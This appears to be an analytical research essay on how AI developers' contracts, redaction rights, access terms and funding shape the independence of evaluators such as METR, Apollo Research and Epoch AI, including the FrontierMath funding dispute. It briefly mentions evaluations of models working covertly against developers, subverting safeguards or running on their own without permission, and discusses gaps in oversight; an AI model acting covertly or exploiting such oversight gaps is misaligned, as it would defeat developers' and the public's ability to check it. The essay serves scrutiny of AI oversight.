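Suppose five equally honest evaluators would estimate a company's chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If the company can guess which evaluator is the most optimistic and invites only that one, the public sees an honest estimate of 1%, even though the average of the five is 3%.

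Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about companies engaging "overly-friendly evaluators". She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She proposes that evaluators publish their evidence and methods so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and tough.

Companies can also choose evaluators by subject. A company with good biological safeguards but poor monitoring of its agents could invite only biologists, who would truthfully give it a good report. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have done this. Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has had reason to worry about AI safety since the attack. OpenAI asked Apollo Research to look for models working covertly against their developers, a subject on which the findings could make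 OpenAI look very bad.

### Access, tokens and time

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports on particular models, going back to 2023. METR produced twelve of them, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models, in partnership with developers. It wrote the other three with no company involvement. They cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run.

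METR could also pay to use an American model once it is on sale. But ordinary customers can't test the model before its release, and they can't see how the company uses it internally or what its monitoring has caught. If a developer ended METR's access, METR's next report on that developer would contain less information or wouldn't exist. An evaluator that expects to need the same access again therefore has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer.

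Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. But this gives a developer less power than it might seem, at least once it has made a public promise. Amodei named METR in his essay, and expelling its team after a harsh report would itself be an embarrassing news story. Publicity is nearly all the leverage an unpaid evaluator has, so an evaluator that agrees to let a company withdraw quietly gives up most of its leverage.

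Free tokens matter because evaluations involve running the same task many times. If a model does something dangerous in 5% of attempts, testers have a 60% chance of missing it in ten attempts but less than a 1% chance in a hundred. A developer could therefore make its model look safer just by cutting an evaluator's token allowance. Losing the tokens would also hurt METR's general research, which is unrelated to the company concerned. METR therefore depends at least somewhat on developers for its operations, which Anthropic says an evaluator should avoid.

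A shortage of time has a similar effect. For its November assessment of research speed at Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In that time, roughly half a person-year, METR held about fifteen interviews at a company that employs thousands. Apollo's project at OpenAI has about four times as much staff time. With less time, evaluators usually drop the slowest work first, such as reading transcripts that no automatic filter has flagged. Their report can admit this, but many readers will still take "we found no evidence of X" to mean X isn't there.

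### Confidentiality and redaction

Evaluators have to promise confidentiality to get access. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This is sensible security, but fewer colleagues can check the work, so a mistake or an overly generous reading is more likely to go unnoticed. METR's levels also cover its relationships with developers and its funding, so outsiders may not learn about every tie relevant to a report.

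A redaction right goes further by letting the company remove material from the evaluator's own text. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, the redactions were mild. Replying to a reader's question, METR's Lucas Sato said they covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on August 1. He said none had affected METR's conclusions.

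Heavier redaction could mislead readers even when everything left in the report is true. An evaluator might have six pieces of evidence about a company's monitoring, three favorable and three unfavorable, and judge the monitoring mediocre. If the company removes two of the unfavorable pieces as confidential, the verdict stays the same but looks harsh, and a reader who weighs the remaining evidence will side with the company.

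A developer can also withhold information by leaving it out of a report instead of redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered a report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any particular redactions, so a review of the redactions alone would have found no problems. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as an internal survey of how staff use the models, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out.

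### Being invited back

Evaluators usually want to work with the same developers again. METR studied four developers in early 2026 and tentatively planned to repeat the study later that year. It has also agreed to one assessment at OpenAI and preliminarily agreed to another, so it will write up the first while the second is still unsettled.

This could soften a report in ways the evaluator barely notices. An investigator who has had a long argument with a company about one deleted paragraph may accept the next deletion, and may write "could be improved" in the report after writing "poor" in the notes. Outsiders almost never see such choices, but METR has described some of its own.

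### The companies that could leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

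METR then wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report covering all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after they commented, either for accuracy or to add information. They had no right to approve the public report, which was a real improvement on some earlier agreements under which METR had needed company approval to publish.

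However, any company could leave the pilot any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Four companies are known to have stayed, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth began the process, disliked its private report and withdrew. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is. Each participant could also threaten to leave with almost no risk to its reputation, which gave METR a reason to be accommodating in negotiations.

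METR accepts that this affected its work. Its report explains that METR depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it had "a relatively high bar for what redactions we pushed back on". It goes on:

- "In some cases we refrained from making an unflattering claim", METR writes, because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".
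- METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.
- It mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls "a subjective judgment call". Some interesting details that supported its main claims disappeared without any note.

METR stands by its conclusions, and it is probably reasonable to cut claims that are weak and irrelevant. However, METR mentions cutting only claims that were unflattering to companies, so it is unclear whether it would have cut equally weak flattering ones. If it kept those, the report is slightly too favorable to individual companies, even though every sentence in it might be accurate.

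The decision to avoid comparisons probably matters more. Someone deciding which company's agents to use, or which company to regulate first, would want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards. A joint report that doesn't show this protects the worst performer at the expense of the other three.

One commenter on METR's post wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring of 2026, when companies took part as a favour, but it became less true in September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised to bring in evaluators. The commenter also thought METR had held back the unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. METR doesn't quite admit this, but it describes those decisions right after explaining how much the relationships matter.

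### The terms at Anthropic

The arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15 gives six METR staff much more than the pilot did. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that they have company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publish its conclusions about safety and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

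The older terms, including the veto, still applied to the misalignment review that METR published five days later, because Jurkovic and colleagues had taken it on before the new policy. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and did not have the wider access.

Giving up the veto is a meaningful concession, even though Anthropic can still redact, because it makes a bad finding harder to hide without the public noticing. A vetoed report never appears, but readers can see when a company has redacted half of a report and can ask why.

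The wider access also creates some new dependence on Anthropic. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's machines, and employers can usually monitor the laptops they issue. An Anthropic engineer might hesitate to report something awkward to an evaluator over the company's network. METR could reduce this problem by giving Anthropic staff another way to reach its team.

Employee-like access also doesn't help outsiders check METR's conclusions, because they can't repeat an assessment that relies on a private conversation or an internal dashboard. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

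### What Anthropic removed in November

METR assessed the speed of research at Anthropic from August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, to October 29. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR based this on internal benchmark results, figures on training compute and headcount, and data on how staff used AI. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

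METR's agreement still let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says that its table of evidence and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that was important to those findings. It published a companion review of Anthropic's own risk report the same day, on the same terms, and likewise described there every redaction that had mattered to its conclusions.

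However, METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to conceal. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it all together. METR therefore said that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

The redacted evidence was ambiguous, and reasonable people who saw all of it might have disagreed about what it meant. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, whereas if the evidence had been a single decisive measurement, they would have needed to trust only its honesty. Friendships, fears or the hope of another invitation could influence that judgment without anyone being dishonest.

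Six weeks earlier, Cotra had set almost exactly the opposite goal. She wrote that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but as far as possible shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had got "pretty far" towards this, although it didn't include the investigators' prompts or code. She also thought a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could.

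Judging by the two reports, evaluators may have to choose between publishing detailed evidence and investigating widely. OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators publish detailed evidence, but only about one incident, and its safeguards were off limits. Anthropic let METR look into the pace of research across the whole company, but withheld most of the best evidence. The OpenAI report is more useful to a sceptic who wants to check METR's reasoning, while a reader who already trusts METR will learn more from the Anthropic report.

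### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors nine weeks after Altman pledged employee-like access. Its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes more limited access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

An evaluator with an employee's access can come across things by accident, such as a message from an engineer mentioning that a monitor has been off for a week. An evaluator whose access depends on the needs of a particular evaluation has to know what to ask for. In its first assessment at OpenAI, for instance, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it would have no particular reason to find out if something worse happened in a smaller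 one.

Apollo's assignment is broader and includes whether models have tried to subvert safeguards while in use by OpenAI's staff. Its redaction terms are also better than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it couldn't answer.

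A ban on redacting findings because they are unfavourable is hard to enforce. Nearly every unfavourable finding about an unreleased model is also confidential, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead. Still, the clause gives Apollo grounds to object if OpenAI keeps removing unfavourable findings while leaving in favourable ones that are equally confidential.

| Engagement | Can the company stop publication? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? |
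|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment report | Yes, by veto | Any part | METR reported that there were none |
| METR's study of four developers | Not the joint report, but each company could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted only those it thought highly relevant |
| METR's work under Anthropic's newer terms | No veto on conclusions about risk | Non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |
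| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo says it will publish two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How they affect its conclusions |

Mowshowitz is right that these agreements fall short of the pledge. The access is partial, and the projects with a published length will end within months, whereas the pledge was modeled on ongoing access. He accepts that the agreements may well satisfy the White House Accord, which is less demanding. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", because OpenAI's researchers will be the main audience and will use the findings to improve their training runs.

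But OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, and as Mowshowitz says, nobody was forcing the company to do anything. He hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger arrangement. Using several evaluators also provides a check that employee-like access for one team would not. If Apollo and METR both examine misbehaviour during training and one is too gentle, the other's report may show it.

The gap between the pledge and the agreements illustrates developers' leverage. Altman set the terms of his promise, OpenAI decided what would count as keeping it, and the evaluators could only accept or refuse the offer. Refusing would have been a strong protest, but it would also have left them knowing less about OpenAI's models, so it isn't surprising that all four signed.

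### Are the reasons for redaction good ones?

Anthropic says it does not make all its safety evidence public because malicious actors could use some of it and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It defended the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The argument about malicious actors is convincing for some material, such as a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard. It has little to do with research speed, since information like Anthropic's headcount figures would not help anyone commit a crime.

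The argument about rivals is more plausible for the November assessment than for most safety reviews, because competitors could easily use evidence about how AI speeds up research. If Anthropic found that AI helped a great deal with one stage of research and hardly at all with another, a competitor would know where to spend its money. Anyone who fears that AI progress is already too fast should not want METR to publish such a finding, and METR's staff presumably understand this.

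Anthropic's explanation may well be sincere, but it is very weak evidence of the company's motives. Keeping rivals slow is good for Anthropic whether or not it is good for the world, so a company that cared only about profit would have made the same redactions and could have given the same reason.

It also supports keeping less secret than one might think. Cotra argues that competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. If one developer finds a better way to monitor its agents, the others need enough detail to copy it. Withholding that detail would slow rivals down in monitoring, where everyone should want them to catch up. A company that takes its own argument seriously should redact what helps others build more capable models and publish what helps them make models safer, although some facts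 will do both.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a harder case, from Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

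The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic's best guess was below 2. But it left out Anthropic's doubt, which would have been almost useless to a competitor and would mainly have shown outsiders how close Anthropic thought it was to a level it was telling them it had not reached. A wish to keep the message simple or reassuring explains the omission better than concern about rivals does.

On the other hand, we know about this only because Anthropic showed METR the private version and then let METR publish the comparison. The facts were embarrassing, and Anthropic could have redacted the figures because they were confidential. Letting METR publish them is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not use its redaction right simply to protect its image, at least in this case.

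A reviewer who has read the unredacted text can test a developer's reasons for redacting it better than any outsider. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redaction decisions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers must still trust METR, but only on whether the redactions were justified, which is a much narrower question than how dangerous the model is. Such a review also makes careless redaction riskier for the company, because METR can report that a passage was removed without good reason.

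Evidence that would help a rival in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year or two later, when every developer has built something similar. If concern about accelerating other developers is the only reason for the November redactions, Anthropic should be willing to let METR publish most of the missing evidence at that point.

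## What went wrong when OpenAI funded Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark?

In late 2024, Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI didn't let it say publicly who had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch had less freedom than METR, which could at least tell its readers that Anthropic had removed evidence. Epoch has since published most of the contract's terms, which makes this the clearest documented case of a developer's contract limiting what an evaluator told the public.

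### A benchmark with an unnamed sponsor

Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, so that the answers would not end up in models' training data. The best models of the time solved less than 2% of the problems. Epoch's paper on the benchmark did not mention OpenAI.

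On December 20, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and announced that it had solved 25.2% of the benchmark's problems. The same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch added a sentence to its paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Epoch did not say there that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

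That came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had not informed contributors. Most of them had believed that only Epoch would use their problems. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who used those words to describe OpenAI's presentation of o3. He said OpenAI should reveal its business terms with Epoch and the extent to which it had trained on the material.

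Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes an apology from Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director: "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source or OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

Epoch AI gave a fuller account on January 23 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Some of them knew, but many did not, and that was Epoch's responsibility rather than a result of OpenAI's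 terms.

### How the terms affect a score

OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to a set of 50.

The secrecy mattered because people who know that a company sponsored a test will ask whether it has seen the questions. For about six weeks, outsiders had little reason to ask. OpenAI decided when to end the secrecy, and it did so on the day it announced a record score.

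A company with access to the solutions could train its model on them. The model would then repeat memorized answers, and its score would be a poor measure of its ability to solve new problems. Even without training on the solutions, a company can gain an advantage by running many versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one that does best.

Luck alone wouldn't add much to a score this way. Suppose a model can really solve 10% of the 180 problems in the set OpenAI used. If OpenAI tried twenty equally good versions and reported the luckiest, that version would score about 14%. The larger effect would come from using the problems to guide research, which would make the model especially good at FrontierMath's kind of question. Some of that improvement would be real, but readers would overestimate how much of it carried over to the rest of mathematics.

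Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it couldn't share the problems with another developer without OpenAI's written permission. This unequal access left comparisons between OpenAI's models and other companies' open to doubt, even if OpenAI did nothing wrong.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. It is odd that such an important promise wasn't in writing, though a written one would have been just as hard for Epoch to verify and would mainly have made a breach legally riskier. As he described it, the promise covered only training and did not clearly rule out using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further, saying the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all, but outsiders have only his word for this.

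The held-out problems were meant to provide evidence that didn't depend on anyone's word. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has than on similar problems whose solutions are secret, the developer has probably used the solutions. This check did not yet exist in January 2025. Besiroglu wrote as if the held-out set were ready, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it. Glazer promised to test o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen and said, "This will be airtight." Days later, Epoch explained that OpenAI would see the 50 held-out problems, though not their solutions.

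The economist Paul Romer thought this made the held-out set a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* he pointed out that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same. He also attacked Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie, arguing that a company trying to dominate a market can profit from a lie that lasts only a few months.

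Romer was right that the test wouldn't be airtight. But hiring mathematicians to reconstruct the answers would be deliberate fraud, and several people would have to keep quiet about it. A company can contaminate a test much more easily through carelessness, for example if someone copies a file of solutions into the wrong folder. Holding back the solutions protects fairly well against such mistakes.

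### Epoch's own test of o3

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. On April 18, 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model, Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three innocent explanations for the different results. OpenAI may have let the model use more computing power on each problem, used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), or tested it on a different selection of problems. Epoch used 290 problems, while OpenAI used 180. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's tests, so it could not say which of these differences mattered most.

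The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark, also said the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before release.

OpenAI had given some warning in December, when its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with an unusual amount of computing power per problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* noted that OpenAI's published results also included a lower score, close to what Epoch later found. But Chen contrasted the 25% with the 2% achieved by "all offerings out there". He was comparing an unreleased model running at great expense with products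 that anyone could use, and most people remembered the 25%. Marcus's complaint about the presentation was therefore partly justified, whatever OpenAI did with the answers.

The less innocent explanation is that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or tuned it to them. Epoch's low score is evidence against this, although it is sometimes taken as a sign of it. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so the released o3 should have scored far above 10% if it had memorized them. The version OpenAI showed in December could still have been contaminated, but only if OpenAI then removed the memorized answers before release or released a model that had never learned them.

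The smaller o3-mini provides better evidence. OpenAI reported that it had solved 32% of the problems, while Epoch measured 11%. Glazer, who had the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring run, described it in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. The reasoning was extremely long, and the model often caught its own mistakes and backtracked until it found an approach it was confident in. A model reciting answers would have had little need to do this. Glazer also said he was "pretty sure" that the public could not get such performance from o3-mini.

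OpenAI sponsored the benchmark without the public knowing and had access to it that its rivals lacked. This does not prove that OpenAI falsified the 25% score, and extra computing power is the most likely explanation for most of the gap. Epoch's April test couldn't settle the matter because it used the released model. A FrontierMath contributor noted in March 2025 that Epoch had still not published results on the held-out problems, so the conclusive test Glazer had promised was not available during the debate over o3.

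Even an honestly obtained score could mislead. When Glazer heard that o3 had scored 25%, he expected it to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The essay he was commenting on reported that o3-mini, which had a similar FrontierMath score, couldn't solve any recent Olympiad problem its author knew of. The essay suggested that FrontierMath rewarded different skills, because it asks for answers that a computer can check, while the Olympiad requires proofs. Few people could investigate this because nearly all the problems were secret.

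### What the held-out problems showed later

Epoch now publishes comparisons on the held-out problems for some OpenAI models. These cover Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, and Tier 4, a later set of exceptionally difficult problems. In Tier 4, Epoch fixed the weakness Romer had identified by giving OpenAI 28 of the 48 non-public problems and withholding the other 20 completely, including the questions.

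| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the first result, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the others. In Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't been given, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Perhaps those problems happened to be easier.

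The gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a suspicious reader would expect, but Epoch found that it was not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions, the gap would have to be about 15 percentage points to be significant. The check can therefore detect heavy training on the answers, but it would probably miss a five-point gain from tuning a model to the problems.

The check also gets weaker with use, because Epoch has to send its questions to a developer's servers to test a model that runs there. For example, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the held-out Tier 4 questions passed through OpenAI's systems. Epoch has to rely on OpenAI not to collect them.

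### Has Epoch kept its promises?

In January 2025, Epoch promised that future contributors would be able to learn about industry funding and access to their work before they took part. It also promised to disclose such arrangements publicly without being asked. The second promise is easy to check, and Epoch has mostly kept it. Epoch states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and its announcements give the exact number of problems involved.

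Epoch was also open about a test of Grok 4 that xAI paid for in July 2025. It disclosed the payment and the free computing credits, and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results however bad they were. It then published Grok 4's low score of 2% on Tier 4. Technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong, so the score may have been slightly too low.

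Epoch AI may leave engagements worth less than $30,000 off its client list, despite its commitment to disclose "any research sponsorship" by industry. A small payment is unlikely to sway Epoch, but it could come with access to data, which was the more serious problem in 2024. Epoch could easily list every engagement with a frontier developer.

The audit of FrontierMath's data, one of Epoch's two 2026 engagements with OpenAI, found far more errors than Epoch had expected. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on June 12. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* explained that Epoch had previously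 known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and had assumed 10% to be safe.

These errors probably distorted FrontierMath scores more than OpenAI's access did. They also put Epoch in an awkward position, because it worked with OpenAI on an audit that changed the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch's list of clients doesn't show whether OpenAI influenced the corrections. Even a fair correction can help the sponsor. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and only OpenAI models gained from the fix. Epoch published this, but outsiders can't check the correction without seeing the problem.

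There is some evidence that the audit didn't favour OpenAI. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a digital agency, reported that scores rose across models while the rankings hardly changed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 with 88%.

The errors could help settle the original suspicion. If Epoch's answer to a problem was wrong, a model that gave the same wrong answer may well have seen the answer key. Epoch could count how often OpenAI's models did this, compare them with models from companies that never had the key, and publish the totals without revealing any of the problems.

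OpenAI's other 2026 engagement concerns FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that no human had solved when Epoch chose them, so there were no solutions to leak. Epoch sells access to verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed solution works. When it launched the collection in January 2026, Epoch promised in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* to grant access uniformly and to give no company exclusive rights. Schmidt Sciences funded the collection, and Epoch alone owns it.

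These terms are much better than those of 2024, and Epoch AI announced them at the start. Other developers can now buy the same access as OpenAI, but so far none has. Because Epoch uses the proceeds to expand the collection, the benchmark's growth still depends partly on OpenAI.

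## Do the evaluators' findings lean towards alarm or reassurance?

When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3 on a benchmark OpenAI had paid for, the model got less than half the score OpenAI had announced. An evaluator trying to hype AI or please its client would probably not have published that, but one result isn't enough to judge three organizations. Most of the evaluators' findings should make AI look powerful and dangerous if they exaggerate, or flatter the companies they know best if they are too close to developers.

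### The programmers who slowed down

METR's productivity trial counts against the view that METR hypes AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards still thought it had cut it by 20%.

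The study had sixteen participants, too few to show much about programmers in general, and the confidence interval for the extra time they took with AI ran from 2% to 39%. Still, it was evidence that AI was slowing skilled programmers down, and METR studies whether AI will speed up AI research. An organization that wanted to frighten people could have withheld the result.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR called the data unreliable and said the true benefit was probably larger.

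METR gave a good explanation of why AI's real benefit must be higher than the unimpressive figure it measured, though the explanation might make some readers suspicious. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which would have shown a large benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the people who liked AI most.

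METR first found that AI slowed programmers down by 19% and later estimated that it sped them up by 18%, but it wrote that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Twice as fast, give or take

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is much more alarming. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and an answer that testers can grade.

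Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's version includes models it hasn't released. METR found that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, it got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'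 models. METR's team was not unanimous about the headline figure, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Its productivity trial had already shown how badly people judge how much AI speeds them up.

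METR also seems not to have found what it expected, whereas people who reason from their fears tend to find what they predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's staff, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz, who is more worried than METR, thought the team should have expected the acceleration.

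METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is weaker. METR itself called it a guess with substantial uncertainty. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. He starts from a simple model in which progress in software depends on two inputs:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

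If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, a sensible company will also buy more computing power, because researchers with twice as many ideas need to run more experiments. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli means the computing power used for experiments. His objection suggests that governments could slow AI down by limiting computing power for experiments.

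It is less clear whether the assessment is unfavourable to Anthropic. METR agreed with the company's August report that the risk was low, but thought it had understated the acceleration and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes Anthropic's current version of that threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly due to AI automating the research. One would not expect a captured evaluator to tell a company that it may have crossed its own threshold.

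But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its upcoming share offering that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. Investors like to hear that a business is speeding up. The same finding could please an alarmist, a shareholder and a critic of Anthropic's August report, so we can't infer from it which of them METR might have been trying to please.

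Cotra's post also shows how alarmed METR's staff can sound when they speak for themselves. She had not worked on the assessment but thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In her subtitle, she warned that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. METR's document contains no forecasts for future models and lists reasons why the acceleration could be lower or higher than estimated. If the staff's fears affect METR's findings, they did not make the official document as alarming as the post. News reports were less careful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

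### Two verdicts on Claude Opus 4

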